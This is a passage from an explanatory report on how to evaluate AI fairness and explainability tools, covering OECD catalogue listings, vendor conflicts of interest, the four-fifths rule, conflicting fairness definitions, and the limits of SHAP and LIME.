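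Since 2023 the catalogue has grown, and some of its descriptions are now more careful. In *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, Khullar announced a partnership to add technical standards to it. In November 2026 the OECD described a Korean record-keeping kit as an early-stage product that "does not certify compliance". The entry for EduFair-Bench, which tests AI tutors for unequal treatment of students, included the kind of detail a reader needs, that its makers had validated its AI judge against human annotators.

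Two older OECD entries had no warning about the tools' limits. The entry for SHAP, as of February 2026, still called it "theoretically sound" and displayed its 18,717 citations. The entry for AI Fairness 360, as of December 2025, had no accounts from people who had used the tool. Both pages had a link for modifying the entry, but neither showed a record of reported problems.

Another reason for caution is that some entries are not tools for assessing other AI systems. By August 2026 the OECD was listing Amazon Nova Premier, an AI model, and software that looks for anomalies in water use.

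Vendors can still use a listing in their marketing. Holistic AI, a company that sells audits and governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and called them "approved tools". One of them was its bias audit for New York City's hiring law. A customer who saw only that announcement could easily think the OECD had examined the audit and found it good.

### When AI developers supply the tools

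VentureBeat noted that Microsoft, IBM and Google have developed or distributed some of the tools that governments recommend. These companies also build many of the systems the tools measure, which gives them a conflict of interest, since a developer has reason to prefer measures on which its own products do well.

The OECD catalogue has several examples. Salesforce, which sells AI agents for managing customer relations, supplied a benchmark for judging such agents. The entry for Nova Premier refers to an evaluation under Amazon's own safety framework. In the UK government's portfolio of assurance techniques, Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management* promotes SHAP combined with "accelerated computing", which Nvidia's chips provide. Nvidia benefits if banks choose an explanation method that needs a lot of computing power, though it may have no stake in whether a particular bank's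 model passes. The government developed the portfolio with techUK, a trade association whose members' products appear in it, and states that inclusion is not an endorsement.

A conflict of interest can distort a result even if no one falsifies a number. For example, a company's lending model might approve equal shares of men and women but wrongly reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. If the company also supplies a fairness tool that compares only approval rates, the model will pass. The arithmetic will be correct, and the company may believe it chose the right metric.

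Still, it makes sense to let developers supply tools, because they know how the systems work and can afford to build and maintain the software. If they publish the code, outsiders can find its weaknesses. AI Fairness 360, which IBM gave to a foundation in 2020, is open source, so Kaye and Dixon could trace one of its algorithms to the four-fifths rule. Outsiders often can't do this with commercial tools. Ojewale and colleagues found that 42% of explainability tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all the tools they collected.

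Who owns a tool therefore matters less than whether someone without a stake in the result has tested it. A developer's tool with a published outside evaluation deserves more trust than a university's tool with none.

### What to check in the documentation

Dixon told VentureBeat that a tool for removing bias from a huge system might come with no documentation, so users would not know which setting it was made for or who had a financial interest in it. Readers can also use Kaye and Dixon's suggestions for better documentation as a checklist.

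| Check | A useful answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Intended setting | Names the uses, countries and types of model the tool suits, and those it doesn't | "Suitable for any AI system" |
| Validation results | Gives error rates, the test data and the name of the tester | A list of customers, downloads or citations |
| Version history | Dates each change and identifies the version tested | Test results for an older version |
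| Funding and control | Names the funders, the publisher and whoever can change the code | No named owner, or an owner who sells the systems under test |
| Complaints | Offers a way to report faults and shows what happened to earlier reports | Only a sales contact |

A reader should also compare the answers with each other. Suppose a supplier tested version 1 of a fairness tool on American job applications, and a bank in Kenya wants to use version 3 on loans. Even excellent validation results would apply to different software, a different country and a different kind of decision.

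Sometimes the setting a tool was intended for appears only in the sources it draws on. The US Government Accountability Office's framework refers to the software package AI Fairness 360. The documentation for that package's Disparate Impact Remover cites a 2015 research paper, which takes its 80% threshold from the four-fifths rule. Someone planning to use the algorithm on loans could follow these references without reading any code and learn that the threshold was written for hiring.

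If the documentation doesn't answer these questions, the buyer should ask the supplier for the test report, including the failures. A supplier that has tested its tool should be able to produce one. If it can't, the buyer should treat the tool as untested and not rely on a pass for any decision that would be hard to reverse.

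## Testing fairness measures

Many fairness tools rely on a single number, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group selection rate. If a hiring system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, so the system fails the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8.

The arithmetic is simple, so software will usually calculate the ratio correctly. Judging whether the ratio is a valid measure of fairness is harder. An evaluator can begin without access to any AI system, by applying the rule to invented results where the right answer is already clear.

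### Where the rule comes from

Four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines cover how employers should check hiring tests for adverse impact and how they can justify a test that has it. The agencies meant the 80% figure as a first screen for cases that deserved a closer look. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

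The legal theory behind the rule is disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to win such a case. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced the gap. According to Watkins and colleagues, the people who use the rule are regulators with limited resources, working outside court.

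### The rule's status in the United States

An executive order of April 2025 led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, reports that the EEOC has also taken down a 2023 document that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact, and has eliminated many of its statistician and labour economist roles. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination.

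The EEOC now plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines. It projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December 2026, and the guidelines remain in effect until it does.

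Rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, because Congress wrote that liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Workers could still sue, and states could still enforce their own laws. The other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

A separate EEOC proposal could matter more to evaluators because it would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyse hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, nobody can calculate an impact ratio afterwards. The National Law Review article advises employers to continue analysing their data, but under attorney-client privilege, which keeps the results confidential. If employers follow that advice, outsiders will be able to check fewer of the tests.

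A vendor who advertises that its software "meets the EEOC's four-fifths rule" is citing a guideline that the EEOC wants to withdraw. Even before 2025, meeting the rule did not prove that the software was lawful.

### Four test cases

Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply for a job, and the employer selects six of the men and four of the women. The women's selection rate is 0.67 times the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8. Only an even split of the 10 places would pass, so an employer who filled them by a fair lottery would fail the rule about 66% of the time.

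More applicants make a fair process less likely to fail the rule only if the employer also selects more people. With 200 applicants in each group and a 50% chance of selection for everyone, a fair process fails about 3% of the time. If everyone's chance is 5%, it fails about 60% of the time, because the employer selects only about 10 people from each group.

Large numbers create the opposite problem. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the employer selects 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The ratio is 0.83, which is a pass, although the employer selected 1,000 fewer women than men. The gap is about 14 times its standard error (the typical size of random variation), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

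A significance test would detect this gap, but it can't replace the ratio. With a million applicants in each group, a difference between 60% and 59.8% would also be statistically significant, but few people would call it serious. An assessor needs to know both how large a gap is and how strong the evidence is that it is real.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the assessor counts. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to renew claims, and the software approves 98% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes comfortably. But the software rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to lose their benefits. The rejection rate probably matters more to people who depend on the payments.

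A system that approves at least 80% of every group always passes the rule, however its approval rates differ between groups. If it approved everyone in one group and rejected a fifth of another, the ratio of approval rates would be exactly 0.8, which is still a pass. A tool that applies the rule to benefit renewals or identity checks, where most people succeed, may therefore be unable to flag a disparity.

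A system can also treat people very differently without any gap by race or by sex. Suppose 100 people from each of four subgroups apply for a job:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Black applicants | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for race and 1.0 for sex, the best possible result. But white women and Black men have a quarter of the chance that white men and Black women have, a ratio of 0.25. An assessor will find this only by comparing subgroups that combine race and sex.

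Combining characteristics quickly makes subgroups small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so 1,000 applicants would leave an average of 25 in each. Some of those subgroups will fail the four-fifths rule by chance. An assessor can combine several months of data, or treat a low ratio in a small subgroup as a reason to collect more data.

### How the rule became a software metric

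Watkins and colleagues traced how computer scientists turned the 1978 rule into a general-purpose formula called "disparate impact", which developers then built into popular fairness software. They argue that several changes along the way mean the formula no longer describes the rule correctly.

The 1978 text describes what federal agencies will generally regard as evidence, whereas the formula makes a low ratio the definition of disparate impact. The original concerns selection for jobs, but the formula applies to any "positive outcome", such as a loan. It also reduces the comparison to two groups and divides by the rate for the majority rather than the highest rate. (Even the cut-off moved slightly: a ratio of exactly 0.8 passes under the guidelines and fails under the formula.)

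These changes can reverse a result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 1,000 white applicants, 60% of 300 Asian applicants and 30% of 100 Black applicants. Under the 1978 rule, the assessor compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.5, so the system clearly fails. The software formula combines Asian and Black applicants into one group and compares it with the white majority. The combined group's rate is 52.5% (210 of 400), so the ratio is 1.05 and the system passes.

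Watkins and colleagues also object that the formula leaves out everything after the first calculation in a legal case, such as whether the employer can justify the practice or could have used a less discriminatory one. They consider the formula irrelevant to a legal finding. Their argument shows that a program's "disparate impact" result is not a legal conclusion, but it doesn't show that the rule is a bad screen, because they focus on courts and leave aside how regulators use it.

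If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines as planned, the 0.8 threshold will remain in this software around the world, and users will have even less reason to think it has legal force.

### Choices that change the ratio

Two competent analysts can calculate different ratios for the same employer if they choose different comparison populations. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whose numbers an analyst could compare with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population. The choice of statistical test also matters, because two common and reliable tests occasionally disagree.

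Combining different jobs can have a much larger effect. Suppose a company selects 80% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% for office jobs, with the same rates for men and women. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the warehouse, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the office, the company selects 68% of all the men and 32% of all the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0 for each job but 0.47 for the company. The separate figures are the right ones for judging how the company chooses among applicants for a job. However, if the company's own software steered women towards the office jobs, the effect would show up only in the combined figure.

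A hiring process can also fail a fairness test when each of its stages passes. Suppose one program screens CVs and another scores interviews, and each has an impact ratio of 0.85 for the same group. Both vendors can report a pass, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is a fail.

Laws often leave these choices to the assessor. Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that rules such as the EU AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method, which can lead to inconsistent evaluations. An organisation can check for inconsistency by having two analysts assess the same raw data separately. If one reports a fairness score of 0.9 and the other 0.7, the result depends on the analyst as well as the system.

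### Why fairness definitions conflict

Equal selection rates are only one definition of fairness. Another requires equal error rates, so that a lender, for example, wrongly rejects the same share of creditworthy people in each group. A third requires a favourable decision to be equally reliable for each group, so that approved borrowers are equally likely to repay. A system usually cannot satisfy all three when the groups have different base rates, which in this example are the shares of applicants who would repay a loan.

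Suppose 60% of group A would repay and 30% of group B would. The lender's model makes errors at the same rate in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Approved, and would repay | 480 (80% of 600) | 240 (80% of 300) |
| Approved, and would not repay | 80 (20% of 400) | 140 (20% of 700) |
| All approved applicants | 560 (56%) | 380 (38%) |
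| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 86% | 63% |

The model passes a test of equal error rates but fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.68. Approved applicants in group B are also much less likely to repay than those in group A. A better model would still fail the four-fifths rule, because even a perfect model, which would approve exactly the people who would repay (60% of group A and 30% of group B), would have a ratio of 0.5.

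The conflict between the other two definitions follows from a short calculation. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves, and *v* the share of approved applicants who repay. Out of *N* applicants, the lender approves *tbN* people who would repay. Since these make up a share *v* of all approvals, the lender must also have approved *tbN*(1 − *v*)/*v* people who would not repay. There are (1 − *b*)*N* such people among the applicants, so the share of them whom the lender approves is

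*f* = *t* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, then *f* must also differ, unless the lender never approves anyone who would default or never approves anyone who would repay. Suppose the lender adjusts its model so that *t* and *v* are both 80% in each group. It will then approve 30% of the people in group A who would not repay, but only 9% of those in group B.

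Software cannot settle which definition of fairness to use, because the choice depends on why the base rates differ and how errors affect people. If the records understate how reliably group B repays, perhaps because past lenders offered its members worse terms, a test of error rates based on those records will be distorted too, which is a reason to compare approval rates. But if the difference is real, equal approval rates may mean lending to people who cannot repay, which can leave them worse off.

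A developer should choose its main definition of fairness before seeing any results, explain the choice, and publish the results on other measures as well. Otherwise it can pick a measure that its system passes.

### What a composite score hides

Some tools combine several fairness measures into one score. India's voluntary standard, TEC 57050:2023, uses a Fairness Score to rate AI systems. Agarwal and Nene list the standard among the procedures that make evaluations consistent and easy to compare. Agarwal works for the Department of Telecommunications, whose technical centre published the standard. Consistency is useful, but a consistent score can still leave out the information a reader most needs.

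Averaging a fairness measure across characteristics can hide a large disparity in one of them. Suppose a tool averages a system's impact ratios for sex, age, religion, disability and caste. System X has a ratio of 0.9 for each. System Y has a ratio of 0.5 for caste and 1.0 for the other four. Both score 0.9, although system Y selects people from one caste group at half the rate of another.

The developer of system Y could also have raised its score without changing the system, by adding characteristics on which it had no gap. The average would have been 0.75 if the tool had covered only caste and sex, but adding three characteristics with no gap raised it to 0.9.

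Any composite that lets a good result offset a bad one has this weakness. If it combines conflicting definitions of fairness, its weights also determine how much a reduction in one kind of unfairness can offset an increase in another. Setting those weights is an ethical choice that readers can't see in the final number. A composite also adds no information that its parts lack. The hiring system that selected 20% of white women and Black men would get a perfect score if the composite measured race and sex only separately.

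Kaye and Dixon warn that a score can seem "deceptively simple to interpret". Someone who receives an Indian Fairness Score should ask for the results on each measure and for each characteristic, and look at the worst first. A tool could also report the lowest result instead of an average, which would give system Y a score of 0.5.

### The case for a crude threshold

There are still good reasons to use the four-fifths rule as a screen. It requires only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, so a small employer can apply it without a statistician. A regulator with few staff and hundreds of employers to check can use it to decide where to look first. The fixed threshold also makes it harder for a company to decide after the test that its gap is acceptable.

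When enough people apply, the rule reliably distinguishes a large gap in selection rates from a fair process. Suppose 200 people from each group apply, and the true chance of selection is 50% for one group and 25% for the other. The observed ratio of selection rates will fall below 0.8 more than 99% of the time. If the true chance is 50% for both groups, the process will fail the rule only about 3% of the time.

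This defence holds only if someone follows up. If investigators examine a low ratio with better methods, a false alarm takes up some staff time. But if the inquiry stops whenever the ratio is above 0.8, nobody will discover the 1,000 missing women or the fivefold difference in rejections. The threshold also needs new testing before anyone uses it for decisions with very high or very low selection rates.

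### What to report beside the ratio

Most of these problems become visible if the assessor publishes a few more numbers. A useful report on the hypothetical lender would contain the following:

| What to report | The lender's result | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 560 of 1,000 approved in group A, 380 of 1,000 in group B | Others can recalculate the ratio or use another test |
| Ratio and its uncertainty | 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.75 | Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap |
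| Rejection rates | 44% and 62% | A high approval rate can hide a large gap in rejections |
| Subgroups | The same figures for men and women within each group | Gaps can cancel out in the totals |
| Error rates | 20% of creditworthy applicants rejected in each group | The gap in approvals does not come from unequal error rates |
| Reliability of approvals | 86% and 63% of approved applicants repay | An approval means different things for the two groups |

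The confidence interval is especially informative when the numbers are small. For the employer that selected six of 10 men and four of 10 women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.67, which fails the test, but the interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 1.66. An assessor who reports only the ratio and the failure hides the fact that the data are compatible with severe discrimination against women, with none, or with discrimination against men.

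Error rates are the hardest of these figures to obtain. A lender learns whether its approved customers repay, but it usually can't find out whether the people it rejected would have. An employer has the same difficulty with applicants it did not hire. The assessor has to estimate the missing outcomes, for example from a trial in which the lender approves a small random sample of people the model would have rejected. The assessor's report should describe how the estimate was made, because a poor estimate can make unequal error rates look equal.

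## Testing tools that explain AI decisions

Kaye and Dixon found two feature attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, in official guidance from several governments. Both can divide the credit for a single result, such as the rejection of a loan application, among a model's inputs. An evaluator can learn a good deal about these shares from simple arithmetic before running any software.

### How SHAP divides the credit

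SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the payoff. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the baseline, which is the model's average score.
2. Reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected score.
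3. Repeat this for every possible order, because an input's effect can depend on what the software already knows.
4. Average each input's contributions over all the orders.

Suppose a lender's model has a baseline score of 0.30. For one applicant, knowing only income raises the expected score to 0.50, knowing only age raises it to 0.40, and knowing both raises it to 0.80.

| Order | Income adds | Age adds |
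|---|---|---|
| Income, then age | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Age, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income gets 0.30 and age gets 0.20. Together they account for the whole difference between the baseline and the applicant's score.

Suppose the data include income twice, as an annual figure and a monthly one. If the value of a set of inputs depends on the information it carries, age with either income column gives 0.50, and so does age with both. Age adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second or third, so its average is 0.23. The two income columns split the rest and get 0.13 each. Age moves from second place to first, although the model's decision is the same. With four income columns, age would get 0.26, more than the four income columns combined.

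Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derived the general formulas behind this example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They point out that in a fairness audit, two auditors can get different figures for the same model if a harmless-looking column perfectly matches a sensitive one, such as sex, and only one auditor counts both columns. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) reports a similar effect in an experiment on data with a known formula. Adding redundant columns changed SHAP's results, and adding up the shares of the related columns did not restore the original figures.

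The effect of a duplicate depends on the version of SHAP. The example uses the "conditional" version, in which a column gets credit for the information it contains. In the "interventional" version, a column gets credit only if changing it can change the model's output, so a copy that the model doesn't use gets zero. But this version fills in missing inputs with values from other people's records, which can create impossible applicants, such as someone with an annual income of £60,000 and a monthly income of £1,000. The model's scores for these applicants affect the explanation, even though there were none like them in the training data.

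Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in conditional terms, but their general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, usually treats the inputs as independent. This in effect produces the interventional version, according to Kumar and colleagues. Two products advertised as using SHAP can therefore give different shares for the same decision, so a buyer should ask which version each calculates.

SHAP owes some of its reputation to Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one way of dividing the credit has three desirable mathematical properties. But the proof takes the list of inputs as given and does not show that the shares match what people mean by importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which even exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

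*MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one input affects a second, the second affects a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Someone who knows the third input learns nothing more about the outcome from the other two, but the Shapley formula gives those two about 39% of the credit.

### How LIME depends on chance

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to approximate a complicated model near a single case. The software does the following:

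1. It makes many altered copies of the case at random, for example by deleting different words from an email.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results, using only a few of the inputs.

The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. The software draws new copies each time, so two runs on the same case can produce different formulas.

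In *S-LIME* (2021), researchers trained a model on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on the same randomly chosen case, keeping the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. A doctor who ran LIME once could not have told which of the five features would be missing from another run.

A developer can make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which copies the software draws. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists this as one way to ensure consistency. But the tool then repeats a single draw, and another seed might still give a different explanation. Drawing more copies should help, although LIME comes with no minimum number that guarantees a stable one.

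LIME's results also vary with its reference, the values it substitutes for the parts it removes, such as a grey patch in an image. A larger sample does not remove this variation. In the experiments in *GLIME* (2023), different references led to different lists of top features even with more than 2,000 copies. The average overlap between the lists stayed below 0.7, where 1 means identical.

### What happens when an input changes

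People who are refused a loan usually want to know what they could change. SHAP does not show this, because it compares the applicant with the baseline. Suppose a model uses only age, and its score rises until 50 and then falls. A 55-year-old scores 0.7 and the average applicant scores 0.5, so SHAP gives age a share of +0.2. This applicant's score will drop next year, even though the positive share seems to suggest that being older helps. If another applicant scored exactly 0.5, age would get a share of zero, even though the model uses nothing else.

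LIME comes closer to answering the question because it looks at similar cases, but its weights describe a simple formula that only approximates the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model behaves in a complicated way even across similar cases.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on SHAP and other methods with two properties. The shares a method assigns to the inputs must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share must depend only on that input's effect. The theorem applies to models at least as flexible as an ordinary neural network, but not to linear models. It does not cover LIME.

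An analyst may have to decide from SHAP values alone whether raising an input would raise or lower a model's score. A coin flip would be right for about half the models whose score would rise and half of those whose score would fall, so the two success rates would add up to 100%. The theorem shows that the analyst cannot guarantee a higher total. Any SHAP value can occur with any model behaviour near the applicant, because the value also depends on how the model treats very different people.

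This is a worst-case result, and SHAP could still work well on the models people actually build. The researchers therefore tested it on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained 10 neural networks on each dataset and examined 20 cases per network. For each case, they checked whether the explanations could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output responded to the input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

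Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that values near zero do not justify that conclusion.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, because a simple summary can't be expected to capture a very complicated model. But it also proves that attribution can fail on simple functions, even if only one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs. In the lender's example, treating the two income columns as one group would restore the original shares of 0.30 and 0.20.

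To find out how changing an input affects a model's output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in 10 inputs. The check never flags a model that doesn't respond, and it detects more than 90% of those that do, provided their output cannot jump too sharply. A lender can probably run a credit model that many times, though a real change in someone's income might also affect other inputs.

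### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-one said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared most about whether the methods listed the same top inputs in the same order and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the score.

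The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on news articles than on tables of data. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in 10 of the top 11 words held the same position in both rankings. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized. But when LIME and Kernel SHAP explained images by dividing them into patches, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. On the same images, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

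SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, because SHAP compares a case with the average and LIME compares it with similar cases. A bank that has to give an applicant one reason for a refusal must still choose between them.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would trust. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults, because an accurate explanation of a model with a strange fault should be counterintuitive.

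In the paper, 12 of only 14 people (86%) gave answers that showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

### How data scientists misread the charts

People can misread even a correct explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results.

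The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. Participants identified 2.5 of them on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Most participants correctly answered the two that were fairly direct questions, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work. The other four were faults in the data, and one to four of the 11 participants noticed each. Only three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, the kind of duplication that can change SHAP's ranking.

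For one of the faults, the researchers had replaced the real ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which created a spike in the predictions. A participant who saw the spike commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their own understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Among SHAP and GAM users combined, only 5.6% accurately described the score on charts explaining a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all. About half the respondents saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others, but they rated it about as ready for use.

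More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model. Even so, an auditor's report that "data scientists reviewed the SHAP explanations" is weak evidence unless it also includes what they found and how they checked it.

### Why explanations cannot certify fairness

A lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still judge their members by different standards. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and gives more weight to the other's income. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this, so people may turn to explanations to check whether the model's reasons are fair.

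Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, argue that explanations cannot establish whether a model is fair. If an explanation tool can only feed inputs to a model and observe the outputs, a fair model and an unfair one can produce the same explanations. An explanation that shows a model relying on ethnicity gives an auditor good reason to investigate, but finding no such explanation does not prove that the model is fair. Developers can also manipulate explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair.

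The survey cites evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for minorities, often because the data contain fewer people like them. A tool's average accuracy can hide this, so an evaluator should measure accuracy separately for each group.

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that EU and US policy relies on explanations that current methods often cannot deliver, and that compliance could become a "box-ticking" exercise. A law that requires companies to explain AI decisions does not ensure that the explanations are correct.

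### How explanations help developers

LIME and SHAP are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This pattern was peculiar to the dataset and would not help the program classify posts from elsewhere.

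The developers could check LIME's explanation before acting on it by counting the words in the data themselves. If LIME had pointed to the wrong word, they would have lost a few minutes. A similar error in an explanation sent to a rejected applicant could lead that person to spend months fixing the wrong thing.

Some of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed used the charts this way. One saw the spike in predictions and asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly recommends treating explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

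### Models that people can read directly

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urged developers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, she argues that explanations produced afterwards may not faithfully represent what the model does. For example, if a scorecard adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment, people can read the reasons for a score directly from the scorecard instead of estimating them.

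Simple models are not always less accurate than complex ones, though that is the usual objection to them. In Kaur's study, the GAM was 90.7% accurate and the more complex model 90.4%. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, a logistic regression and a neural network both predicted a criminal-risk rating with 84% accuracy. On German credit data, the logistic regression scored 74% and the neural network 70%, a difference of only eight people in a test set of 200. All of these data sets were tables with a modest number of columns. For images and text, complex models are often more accurate, and a simple one may not be a realistic alternative.

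Popoola and Sheppard also favour interpretable models. They set out five conditions for fair explanations, such as applying the same criteria to similar people in different groups. In their judgement, interpretable models can fully meet four of the five, while SHAP and LIME can fully meet none. An interpretable model can still be unfair, but an auditor can see which rule causes the unfairness.

People don't always question a model they can read. The participant who accepted the spike at age 38 was looking at a GAM, which is an interpretable model. A scorecard with hundreds of lines would be hard for anyone to follow. Still, a lender or benefits agency buying a complex model for data that fit in a table should ask the vendor how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable one. If the answer is "almost none", the buyer has little reason to accept estimated explanations.

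### Three tests for a buyer

The buyer should run the tool on some real cases at least 20 times each, with a different random seed each time. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures for this, which *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) also describes. One records how consistently the tool selects the same inputs, and the other how consistently it gives them the same weights. If the main reason for a refusal changes from run to run, the bank should not send it to a customer. A stable result shows only that the tool is consistent, since it could give the same wrong reason every time.

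The buyer should compare the explanations that different methods give for the same case. Suppose SHAP's top three inputs are income, debt and age, and LIME's are income, age and postcode. The lists share two inputs, but only income has the same position in both. The buyer should also check whether both methods show that income lowered the score. Before the test, the buyer should decide how much the results must differ before a case goes to a human reviewer.

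Some tools combine such checks into one score. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) gives agreement between SHAP and LIME a weight of 30%, so a decision could score 0.7 out of 1 even if the two rankings were unrelated. The buyer should ask for the agreement figure separately. High agreement is reassuring but does not prove the explanation is right, because both methods can make the same mistake.

One way to test an explanation tool is to run it on a model whose reasons are already known. A bank could build a practice model that scores people on income and debt, with a deliberate fault such as a large penalty for anyone from five chosen postcodes. It could then run the tool on 50 applicants from those postcodes. If the tool lists postcode as the main reason for 30 of them, it has caught this fault 60% of the time. The bank should also run the tool on a version without the penalty, to count false alarms,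 and on data with a duplicate postcode column, to see whether the fault ranks lower among the tool's listed reasons.

The practice model should be about as complex as the real one, because attribution methods work best on simple models and could pass a test on a simple model but fail on the real one. The bank should then give the explanations to the staff who will use them, without mentioning the penalty. Even if the tool lists postcode first, it can still fail in practice if the staff decide that this ranking makes sense.

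## Testing privacy assessments and privacy metrics

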